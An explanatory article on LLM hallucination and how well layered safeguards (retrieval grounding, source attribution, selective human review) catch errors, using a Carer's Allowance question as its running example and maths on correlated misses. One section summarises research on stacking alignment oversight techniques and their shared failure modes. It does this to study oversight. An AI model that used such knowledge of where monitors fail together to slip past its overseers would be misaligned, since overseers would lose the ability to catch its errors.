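# Combining Safeguards for Generative AI: Retrieval, Source Attribution and Selective Human Review

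## What goes wrong when a model answers from memory, and three safeguards against it

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until its predictions fit an enormous collection of documents. The finished model has only the weights and whatever traces of the documents training left in them. A parametric model answers from those traces alone, without looking anything up. Some of what it writes is fluent but false, a well-known defect that researchers call hallucination.

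Three safeguards are widely used against the errors a model makes when it answers from memory. A safeguard is any measure that prevents an error or catches it before it does harm. Retrieval grounding finds relevant documents for the model to base its answer on. Attribution-based generation produces answers in which each claim points to a source passage that should support it. Selective human oversight sends risky or doubtful answers to a person. Engineers often stack safeguards, each called a "layer", in the hope that one will stop errors that another misses.

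### How a false answer comes out looking like a true one

The model treats a question as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is then

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x, y_{1:i-1})$$

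where $y_i$ is the answer's $i$-th token. Truth has no term in this product. True continuations do tend to be likely when the training text was plentiful and mostly right, which is why models get so much right. Where the text was thin, contradictory or old, some continuation still comes out on top, and the model writes it in the same even tone as everything else.

The sentence "You can earn up to £___ a week" is grammatical with any number in the gap, so a reader who does not already know the figure cannot tell from the sentence whether it is right. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) points out that older language models often produced plain nonsense, which made their errors easier to spot. Newer models write better, so their errors are harder to see.

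The word "hallucination" covers two kinds of error. Output can be false about the world (a factuality error), or it can depart from the documents or instructions that the model received (a faithfulness error). Either can occur without the other. For example, an answer can be false because it faithfully repeats an outdated leaflet, or it can add a correct date from memory that does not appear in the supplied text.

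### One question about a benefit

Suppose someone in England asks a chatbot in December 2026: "I look after my mother for 40 hours a week. I earn £208 a week after tax and National Insurance, and £20 of that goes into a pension. Can I get Carer's Allowance?" Carer's Allowance is a state benefit for people who look after a disabled person. The UK government's *Proposed benefit and pension rates 2026 to 2027* lists it at £86.45 a week.

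The official guidance, *Carer's Allowance*, sets the earnings limit at £204 a week "after tax, National Insurance and expenses". Half of any pension contribution is also deducted, according to Carers UK's *Carer's Allowance and the earnings limit*, which brings the asker's earnings down from £208 to £198, within the limit. The mother must also receive a qualifying benefit such as Attendance Allowance, according to Citizens Advice's *Carer's Allowance*, but this condition is missing from the question. Leaving aside the rules on residence and study, the right answer is yes, provided the mother receives such a benefit.

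An unaided model can get this wrong in several ways, and the most likely is probably an outdated fact. The limit was £151 in 2024-25 and £196 in 2025-26, according to Which?'s *Carer's Allowance explained*, so a model trained mostly on text from before April 2025 will tend to write £151 and tell the asker they don't qualify. If the mother does get a qualifying benefit, that mistake costs the asker nearly £4,500 a year. The £151 limit was once correct, and an older copy of *Carer's Allowance* gives that figure.

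A model may also never have learned a fact. Every summary of the benefit mentions the earnings limit, but fewer sources explain how pension contributions are treated. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found that what models memorise depends on how popular the subject is, more strongly for some kinds of fact than for others. A model that has not learned the rule on pension contributions may still answer fluently, deducting the whole contribution or none of it.

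Models invent sources through the same mechanism. Web addresses and regulation numbers follow patterns, and a model that has learned those patterns can generate fake addresses and numbers as easily as new sentences. A user who asks for a reference may get a link to a government page that does not exist.

A model can also misread a document in its input. Here it might find £204, compare it with £208 and answer no, without making the pension deduction. Or it can leave out a decisive condition. "Yes, your earnings are below the limit" is correct about earnings but misleads anyone whose mother receives no qualifying benefit. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) counts both misread and omitted details as contradictions of the source, but omissions pose a different problem for anyone building a checker because they leave no false sentence to find.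 A wrong yes can also cost carers money, because the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the benefit, has asked carers to repay money when their earnings turned out to be too high.

### Giving the model documents

The usual design for retrieval grounding is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They called their model's weights its parametric memory and a searchable index of documents its non-parametric memory. Earlier systems had combined the two to extract short answers from documents, and Lewis and colleagues extended the approach to a model that writes its answers freely.

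Their parametric memory was BART, a model with 400 million weights, tiny by present standards. The non-parametric memory was the Wikipedia of December 2018, which they cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. A second network, the retriever, turned the question and every passage into lists of numbers and scored each passage by how well its list matched the question's. The five or ten best passages went to BART, and in one version of the system the probability of an answer became

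$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $p_\eta(z \mid x)$ is the retriever's weight for passage $z$, and $p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability BART assigns to the answer given the question and that passage. Many later systems skip the joint training and the weighted sum and just put the retrieved text next to the question in the model's input, as *When Not to Trust Language Models* did in 2022.

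A small experiment in the 2020 paper shows that swapping the documents can update the model's answers without retraining. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, built a document index from each date, and asked the same trained model who held each post. It correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%.

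These results also show the method's limits. About three in ten answers were wrong even with the right index, and the drop to 12% and 4% means that an outdated index produces outdated answers. Retrieval also doesn't stop the model from using its weights. On a standard set of questions, the system answered correctly in 11.8% of cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer, so BART must have contributed something from its weights. That helped here, but the model can also add unsupported false claims this way.

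For the carer, retrieval corrects the outdated limit and supplies the pension rule the model never learned, provided that the index holds current guidance and the search finds it. If the older copy with the £151 limit is still in the index, a plain similarity search does not favour the newer one. Splitting documents into passages can also separate rules that need to be read together. The official list of eight conditions, from age to earnings, covers only the carer and leaves out the rule about the mother's benefit. If the search returns only that list, the model gets incomplete guidance that looks complete. The model can also misread the passages even when it has every relevant one, which is why Cossio calls RAG "not foolproof". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises the research as consistently showing that retrieval reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them.

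### Tying claims to sources

With attribution, each claim in the answer to the carer would be followed by a pointer to its source, so the £204 limit would point to one passage and the deduction of half the pension contribution to another. If the software accepts only pointers to passages it supplied, the answer can't link to nonexistent pages. Attribution also makes misreadings easier to catch, because a person or a second program can compare the claim "you earn too much" with the passage on deductions and see that they do not match.

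Attribution tests only whether each statement is faithful to its source. The statement that the limit is £151 passes if it cites the old guidance. The missing condition also goes undetected, because an omission has no citation to check. An answer can therefore have a sound source for every statement and still lead the carer to make a hopeless claim.

### Sending some answers to a person

A benefits adviser reading the draft would very likely ask whether the mother gets Attendance Allowance. Human review is the best of the three safeguards against omissions because people know things that are in neither the passages nor the answer. It is also slow and expensive, so people review only some answers. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, describe the common arrangement, in which automatic checks handle most of the output and people see only the low-confidence cases. A service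 can also select by risk, for instance by sending an adviser every answer that tells someone they are not entitled to money.

The system can also handle a doubtful case without sending it to a person. It can abstain, either by declining to answer or by telling the user that it lacks the evidence. It can also ask the user a question. For this carer, one question about the mother's benefits would settle more than anyone could by checking for an hour.

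Selective review can miss errors in two ways. First, answers that aren't selected go out unreviewed, and Alansari and Luqman note that selection methods based on the model's uncertainty often miss errors the model makes with high confidence. The incomplete yes to the carer, which has current figures and a source for each claim, is likely to be one of these errors. Second, reviewers may accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites research in which help from a language model improved people's checking of claims, except when the model was convincingly wrong, which made their checking worse.

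### Layers, holes and independence

Safety specialists were combining imperfect barriers long before language models existed. In the medical journal BMJ, the psychologist James Reason (2000) compared these barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random, so that harm reaches the patient only when they line up. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a US government glossary entry, lists slices that guard against surgery on the wrong part of the body: labelling left and right on scans, signing the site when surgeon and patient first meet, and checking the records in the operating room. Nuclear engineers call their version defence in depth, and the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) quotes the principle as "consecutive and independent levels of protection".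 The most important part of that principle is independence. Two safeguards fail independently if one is no more or less likely to miss an error when the other has missed it. The IAEA's advisers worry about common cause failures, such as those that can occur when several reactors share a control room, and the safeguards for language models also share a good deal. If the retriever returns the £151 guidance, the model that writes the answer and the program that checks its sources both rely on the same bad passage, so both miss the error.

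### The claim to be tested

Recent surveys recommend combining safeguards. Cossio writes that "no single technique fully eliminates hallucinations across all tasks and domains" and considers hybrid systems the most promising direction. Alansari and Luqman also conclude that no single approach is enough and that complementary techniques work better together. Lamba and colleagues call for coordinated measures, from choosing the training data to generating the answer.

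Part of the support is a theorem, which Cossio reports from a paper called *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Let $f$ be a function that gives the one correct output for every input, and $h_{[i]}$ the model after stage $i$ of its training. The model hallucinates with respect to $f$ if

$$\forall i \;\, \exists s : \; h_{[i]}(s) \neq f(s)$$

that is, if at every stage there is some input $s$ that it gets wrong. For any computable model there is a computable $f$ of which this holds. The proof goes through the model's states one by one and defines $f$ to disagree with each of them somewhere. This is a fine reason to stop promising zero errors. It has little bearing on Carer's Allowance, though, because the construction picks $f$ precisely to contradict the model and gives no hint of how often a model fails on ordinary questions. It does not favour combinations either. A model together with a fixed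 set of documents and an automatic checker is still a computable function, and the same construction defeats it. Only the human reviewer falls outside the proof.

The surveys' experimental evidence is mostly about single techniques. Lamba and colleagues compare eleven ways of reducing hallucination, but the figures come from different datasets and use different measures. For example, they report exact matches on general-knowledge questions for RAG, but a fall in inconsistency from 8.69% to 7.38% on medical questions for a method in which the model reviews its own answer. Such figures don't show what the two methods would achieve together.

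Even if no safeguard is enough alone, the claim that a particular combination is better needs its own evidence. Two safeguards that miss the same errors can do no better together than the better one does alone, and a pair can do worse if one of them makes correct answers wrong. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), checking and correction cut hallucinated content roughly tenfold, but the correction step introduced a third of the errors that remained. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), whose experiments don't fully support its title, found that averaging two error signals was the wrong way to combine them. It also acknowledges that the model acting as judge tends to err when the model it judges does.

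A safeguard's miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags or blocks. The residual error rate is the share of delivered outputs that are still wrong after every safeguard has acted. A combination of safeguards is worth using if, on the same questions, it has a lower residual error rate than its best single safeguard and a tolerable false alarm rate. The separate miss rates are not enough to determine this, because the joint miss rate, the share of wrong outputs that every safeguard lets through, also depends on how much the safeguards' misses overlap.

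## Measuring how often the model is wrong without safeguards

Showing that a safeguard lowers the error rate requires a baseline, which is how often the model alone is wrong on the questions the service will receive. Published figures can't replace that measurement. OpenAI's published hallucination rates for the GPT-5 family range from about 1% to 52%. The lower figure, from *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, is the share of individual claims that were hallucinated in long answers from a model with web access. The higher figure, reported in October 2025, is for a different GPT-5 model on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about hard-to-recall facts.

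### What to count

Suppose a benefits chatbot receives five questions, and a grader splits each answer into separate factual claims.

| Answer | Claims | False claims | Serious falsehood | Decisive omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | no | yes |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | no | no |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | yes | no |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | no | no |
| 5 | none (declined) | – | – | – |

Four of the 20 claims are false, an error rate of 20% per claim. Two of the five answers contain a false claim, so the error rate per answer is 40%, or 50% excluding the declined question. Only one answer contains a serious falsehood, but answer 1 could mislead its reader just as badly by leaving out a condition, so two of the five answers could do harm. If someone printed all the answers on one information sheet, the error rate per document would be 100%.

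The individual claim is the right unit of measurement for finding out which facts a model gets wrong. The whole answer is a better unit for comparing safeguards in a chatbot, because a carer who acts on an answer needs all of it to be right. For a long report that someone signs as a whole, the right unit is the document.

One rate doesn't convert into another. If each claim were false with probability $q$, independently of the rest, an answer with $n$ claims would contain at least one falsehood with probability

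$$1-(1-q)^n$$

OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows how far real answers can differ from the formula's prediction. The model gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong, at about 7.5 claims per response. The formula predicts a falsehood in 29% of responses, but only 4.8% had a major one. Either the errors were concentrated in a few responses or most of them were minor. The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. OpenAI's o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o per claim (12.7% wrong against 12.9%) but worse per response (22.0% against 20.6%).

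Graders need to agree on a severity scale before they start. In a December 2024 BBC study, 45 journalists rated chatbots' answers to 100 news questions from "no issues" to "significant issues", according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. A benefits service can instead grade errors by their consequences, treating a weekly rate that is 10p out as far less serious than wrongly telling a carer they don't qualify, which can cost them the whole benefit.

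Graders will overlook omissions unless they know what a complete answer contains, so someone has to list the required points before seeing any output. Models easily leave out the conditions on a rule. When Which? asked Microsoft's Copilot about cancelled and delayed flights, Copilot wrongly said that a full refund was due in every case.

Abstentions should be counted separately from correct and wrong answers. Counting them as errors makes a system that declines when it lacks evidence look as bad as one that invents an answer, while leaving them out means a system that declines nearly everything can look almost perfect.

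The questions should come from real use, such as chat logs or, before launch, the enquiries that staff already receive. They should include rules that changed recently, because old questions make a model look more accurate than it is. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* notes that most of the claims it tested were older than the test, and that performance on breaking news could be worse. The sample should include extra rare questions where a wrong answer could cost people money, and the analyst should then weight the results to match real use. If 90% of enquiries are general and the model gets 2% of them wrong, while 10% concern entitlement and it gets 12% of those wrong, the overall error rate is 3%. That average hides the higher error rate for the group most likely to lose money. The Open Data Institute found extremely high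 variance and a "long tail" in every model it tested on questions about British public services.

The grader also makes mistakes. OpenAI used a language model with web access to find factual errors in GPT-5.2's answers. A grader like this can check thousands of answers, but if it wrongly flags one correct claim in a hundred, a flawless model will appear to have a 1% error rate. At the low error rates now common, people need to recheck a sample of both the claims the grader flagged and the ones it passed.

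### Why the baseline is not zero

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination to the statistics of training and to the way developers test models. The statistical argument concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as assistants.

It starts from a task that is easier than writing: deciding whether a given statement is valid. Half the test statements are valid ones from the source of the training text, and half are random picks from the set $\mathcal{E}$ of plausible errors. Any language model can do this task if a statement counts as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. A well-calibrated model that hardly ever wrote errors would give them very little probability, and so would sort the statements well. Conversely, a model that sorts them badly must also write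 errors:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an error, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures poor calibration. It compares the share of the model's output with the share of real text that falls among statements to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. Standard training pushes $\delta$ towards zero.

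The bound matters most for facts without a pattern. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, and there are 364 wrong dates for each correct one. A model that hasn't seen the fact can't tell the correct date from the wrong ones, so it can't avoid writing errors. Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen.

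Further training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability $c$ of being right should then answer only if

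$$c-(1-c)\frac{t}{1-t}>0, \quad\text{that is, if } c>t$$

At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

The theorem applies only to calibrated base models, and Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that every model must hallucinate. A program with a calculator and a list of questions and answers makes no errors if it replies "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem also assumes that the training text is free of errors. It therefore doesn't cover the most likely mistake about Carer's Allowance, which is giving the old limit of £151, because the model would be repeating something its training text presented as true. An earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala has a similar gap. According to *Innovation* (2026), a "fact" in that framework is anything that belongs to the source of the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces statements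 that aren't in Wikipedia.

Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework treats all errors as equally bad and can't be used to judge an answer that depends on something the user left out, such as whether the carer's mother receives Attendance Allowance. They prove that guessing is the best strategy under the tests' current scoring, but they report no experiment in which new scoring makes a model hallucinate less. It remains unknown how much of today's error rate comes from the tests.

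### What current models score

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison of models answering from memory. It tests them on factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, and abstentions count as zero. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% correct and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly.

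The same board also lists a separate "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right. For Claude Fable 5.2, that is roughly 12 out of 21, or 57%. Google's Gemini 4 has the lowest rate, 4%, so it got at most 4% of all questions wrong. LFM3-1.7B is third with 8%. Its name suggests 1.7 billion parameters, and a model that small can't answer many of the questions correctly, so its low rate must come from abstaining. Someone choosing a model by this measure alone could end up with one that rarely answers.

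Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, uses the public part of the same benchmark, also without search. Mythos 5.1 got a net score of 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly below its predecessor but within the margin of error. It abstained less often and gave more right answers, but also more wrong ones. It is therefore the better model by accuracy alone, but the older one might suit a service where wrong answers do more harm than missing ones.

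By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. The test measures the share of the new model's responses that contain any error and how often the model repeats the reported error. Because these conversations are unusually error-prone, OpenAI expects the rates to be much higher than in ordinary use.

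The launch announcement gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably from this test. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the figures changed to 2% and 9.4% on launch day and later changed back. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details" about the test, not even the number of questions. Astra's improvement over Sol is large in both versions, but its exact hallucination rate is much less certain, since the published figure halved and then doubled again within about a day.

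The clearest figures on the effect of search are a year old. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post, reports OpenAI's average hallucination rates as 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. Web browsing lowered the rate for GPT-5.2. Aigazine, citing OpenAI's system card, reported that the same model got 0.8% of claims wrong and made a major error in 5.8% of responses on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT use.

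Aigazine also gives that card's figures for GPT-5 Thinking, which are 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses. OpenAI's earlier chart gave 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses for a model of the same name. The claim rate is lower on the card but the response rate is higher, so even figures from one developer are safe to compare only within a single test.

### Answers that change from day to day

All these tests give a model a single score, but a chatbot can answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact set out to measure this inconsistency. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how the charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and assessed the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which covers balance on democratic questions. For the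 first report, staff annotated repeated answers to 22 questions by hand and compared them with benchmark answers. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support.

Full Fact found that many answers were accurate and that no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland differ. Full Fact also found a few clear inconsistencies, including one case where a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

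Measuring a baseline therefore requires asking each question repeatedly. If a model gets a question wrong one day in five, a single test has an 80% chance of recording it as right. Seven daily tests have a 79% chance of catching at least one error, if the days are independent. The baseline also needs a wide range of questions, because ten weeks of answers to 22 questions reveal little about how the model handles the thousands of others that people ask.

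### Waiting for better models

Error rates are falling so quickly that a service might reasonably wait for the next model instead of building safeguards. When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, the best net score was 13 and only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best score is now 67, on a version that Artificial Analysis made harder by removing questions that had become too easy. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance.

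Better models remove some causes of error but not others. Claude Mythos 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, according to Anthropic. It may well have learned this year's earnings limit for Carer's Allowance, but it cannot recall a limit that takes effect in April 2027. It would have to look that up in a current document, which is already a safeguard. Published corrections don't always help either. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several chatbots had repeated false claims both before and after it published articles about those claims.

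Growing use can also cancel the gain. If the error rate falls by two thirds while the number of answers triples, just as many people receive a wrong answer. This is a weaker argument for safeguards than it looks, though, because the cost of checking every answer triples as well. Volume mainly favours measures with a one-off cost, such as cleaning up a document collection. For a check with a cost $c$ per answer, including the cost of false alarms, the test is whether

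$$r\,(1-m)\,H > c$$

where $r$ is the model's error rate, $m$ the check's miss rate and $H$ the average harm from an error. Suppose that 1% of answers are wrong and a check catches half of them. If an error costs the user £4,500, the check is worth £22.50 per answer, enough for several minutes of an adviser's time. If an error costs £20, it is worth 10p.

So a threefold fall in the error rate makes a check unnecessary only if the harm per error does not triple as well. That harm may well grow, because people tend to ask a better model more important questions and check its answers less. Their trust also doesn't follow accuracy closely. In an earlier test and survey by Which?, almost half of AI users used ChatGPT, which had the second-lowest score of the tools tested.

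For low-stakes questions the objection is often right, and a good model with search may be enough. For questions about money, health or legal rights, a service that waits for a better model will keep giving users the current model's errors. It can instead build the checks that are worthwhile now, rerun the baseline whenever the model changes, and drop any check that the remaining errors no longer justify.

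## Calculating what a second safeguard adds

A check that catches most errors leaves few for the next check to catch. The next check's benefit depends on how many of those remaining errors it catches, which its miss rate on errors in general may not predict well.

### The joint miss rate of two checks

Two checks examine every wrong answer. Let $M_1$ be 1 when the first check misses the error and 0 when it catches it, and let $M_2$ record the same for the second check. Averaged over all wrong answers, $M_1$ is the first check's miss rate, $p_1$, and $M_2$ is the second's, $p_2$. The product $M_1M_2$ is 1 only when both checks miss, so its average is the joint miss rate, $p_{12}$. For independent misses, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

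$$p_{12} = p_1p_2$$

If the misses tend to coincide, the joint rate is higher by the covariance of $M_1$ and $M_2$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations turns it into a correlation, $\varphi$. A quantity that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so

$$p_{12} = p_1p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

When both checks miss 10% of errors, this comes to $0.01 + 0.09\varphi$.

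| How the misses relate | $\varphi$ | Joint miss rate | Second check's miss rate on errors the first let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1% | 10% |
| Partly overlapping | 0.4 | 4.6% | 46% |
| Same cases | 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.4, a check that catches nine errors in ten overall catches only 54% of the errors that reach it.

In the earlier example of a benefits service, 1% of answers were wrong and each error cost the user £4,500. A check with a 10% miss rate prevents £40.50 of expected harm per answer. A second check with the same miss rate prevents a further $r(p_1-p_{12})H$, where $r$ is the model's error rate and $H$ is the harm per error. That is £4.05 if the misses are independent, £2.43 if $\varphi$ is 0.4, and nothing if both checks miss the same cases.

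A second check can be useless even when the correlation between the two checks' misses is well below 1. If one check misses 5% of errors and the other 20%, $\varphi$ cannot exceed 0.46, because the better check catches most of the errors that the weaker one misses. At that maximum, the pair misses 5% of errors, the same as the better check alone. The joint miss rate is a safer measure than $\varphi$, and with three or more checks it is necessary, because the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all the checks miss the same error.

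### Why unrelated checks miss the same errors

Two checks can miss the same errors even if they share no parts, because some errors are hard to spot. Suppose a fifth of wrong answers are subtle, and each check misses half of these but catches all the rest. Each check then misses 10% of all wrong answers. If the checks miss subtle errors independently, both miss a quarter of them, which is 5% of all wrong answers. Multiplying the overall miss rates would have predicted 1%.

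In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) traces this explanation to Eckhardt and Lee, who used it to show why separately written programs should fail together. Ghanem adds that a shared origin increases this overlap in failures. If the same kind of model writes an answer and checks it, the patterns that made a false statement likely to be written also make it likely to pass the check. The same checker can therefore be nearly independent of one model and closely tied to another. A person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view also loses some independence from the machine.

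### False alarms accumulate

Every check also flags some correct answers. If a service holds back an answer whenever any one of three checks objects, and each check wrongly flags 5% of correct answers independently of the others, the share of correct answers it holds back is

$$1-(1-0.05)^3 \approx 14\%$$

Overlap helps here. Three checks that raised false alarms on exactly the same answers would hold back only 5%.

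A 14% false-flag rate is a serious drawback when the model is rarely wrong. If 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the three checks flag about 141 correct answers and at most 10 wrong ones. At least 14 of every 15 flags are therefore false, and reviewers will spend most of their time approving correct answers.

A service can reduce false alarms by requiring more than one check to object. For three independent checks that each miss 10% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of correct answers, the choice looks like this:

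| The service blocks an answer if | Errors missed | Correct answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| any check objects | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| at least two object | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| all three object | 27.1% | about 0.01% |

The same three checks can thus be very strict or almost useless depending on the rule that combines them, so "three layers of checking" means little unless that rule is stated.

### Preventing errors changes what is left to catch

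The formula applies when both checks review the same set of wrong answers. Retrieval grounding acts before the model writes, so it changes which errors reach the checker, and the miss rate measured before retrieval was added may no longer apply.

A checker's miss rate measured without retrieval can be far off once retrieval is added, as an invented example shows. An unaided model gets 100 answers out of 1,000 wrong: 80 contain a false fact and 20 leave out a decisive condition. A checker with access to current guidance misses 8 of the false facts and 12 of the omissions, a miss rate of 20%. Retrieval then removes 70 of the false facts but none of the omissions, which leaves 30 wrong answers. At the old miss rate, the checker would miss 6 of them. It actually misses 1 of the 10 remaining false facts and the same 12 omissions, so its miss rate rises to 43% (13 of 30) even though the checker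 itself is unchanged.

The pair still leaves fewer errors than retrieval alone, which leaves 30, or the checker alone, which leaves 20, but well above the number calculated by multiplication. The checker's miss rate may instead fall if the errors that remain after retrieval are mostly misreadings of a passage that the checker can compare with the answer.

Retrieval can also create errors. An outdated leaflet in the index may cause the model to get an answer wrong that it would otherwise have got right, and measurements of the unaided model's errors will not include that mistake. The relevant miss rate for the checker is therefore the share of errors it misses in answers the model writes using retrieved documents.

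Testing a checker on planted errors has a similar problem. Ghanem, writing about software that AI both builds and tests, proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on independently planted flaws. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the checker is worse at finding the errors it will meet in use than planted ones. A developer who tests a source checker by changing a few figures in correct answers could easily overestimate how well it works, since a changed figure is about the easiest error to detect.

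### What a stack of layers is worth

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make a general argument about layering safeguards against catastrophic failures of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Every technique has failure modes, which they define as conditions in which it has a non-negligible chance of failing. Because no technique is dependable enough alone, developers combine several, as in Reason's Swiss cheese model. But a condition that causes one layer to fail may cause the others to fail too, so another layer helps only in conditions where it works and the rest fail.

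In Dung and Mai's example, ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 all fail together with probability 0.0000000001 if their failures are independent. If they always fail together, the probability is still 0.1, ten times that of a single technique that fails once in a hundred. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a technique that fails more often but in different circumstances from the rest.

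They then compare seven techniques against seven possible failure modes. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from an AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. These three share almost all of their failure modes, partly because they all assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it. Debate between AI systems in front of a human judge and direct intervention on a model's internal representations complement each other better, because only one of the seven failure modes clearly threatens both.

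The comparison rests on reasoning about each technique, not measured failure rates, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It also records only whether a failure mode applies, so two techniques that share many weaknesses might still seldom fail together if the conditions that expose those weaknesses are rare. The arithmetic does not depend on this comparison, but its most optimistic result, which assumes independent failures, is hard to verify. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where the required failure rates are extremely low, since nobody can run enough tests to observe a one-in-ten-billion event.

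The same method works for a benefits chatbot. If a leaflet is outdated, neither retrieval nor the source checker will stop the error, but an adviser who knows this year's limit will notice it. If the chatbot misreads a passage, retrieval won't stop the error, but the source checker may. If the answer leaves out a condition, both can miss it. Listing errors this way doesn't give their probabilities, but it shows which second safeguard would mostly stop the same errors as the first.

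### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers had the chance to test whether failures are independent long before language models, because the reliability promised by N-version programming depends on it. In this method, several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority result is used.

Knight and Leveson tested that in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, nine at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not to discuss the work with one another, and a program counted as finished once it passed 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs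 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

Twenty-three of the programs succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. That gap is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

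A program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one program from California failed all of them too, even though the people who wrote the two programs had never worked together. Using the Californian program as a backup would have prevented none of the Virginian program's failures.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in pure mathematics but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a line in two ways, with the reference point at the end or in the middle. Roughly half of all faults occurred in at least two programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may remove individual slips but leave shared misconceptions.

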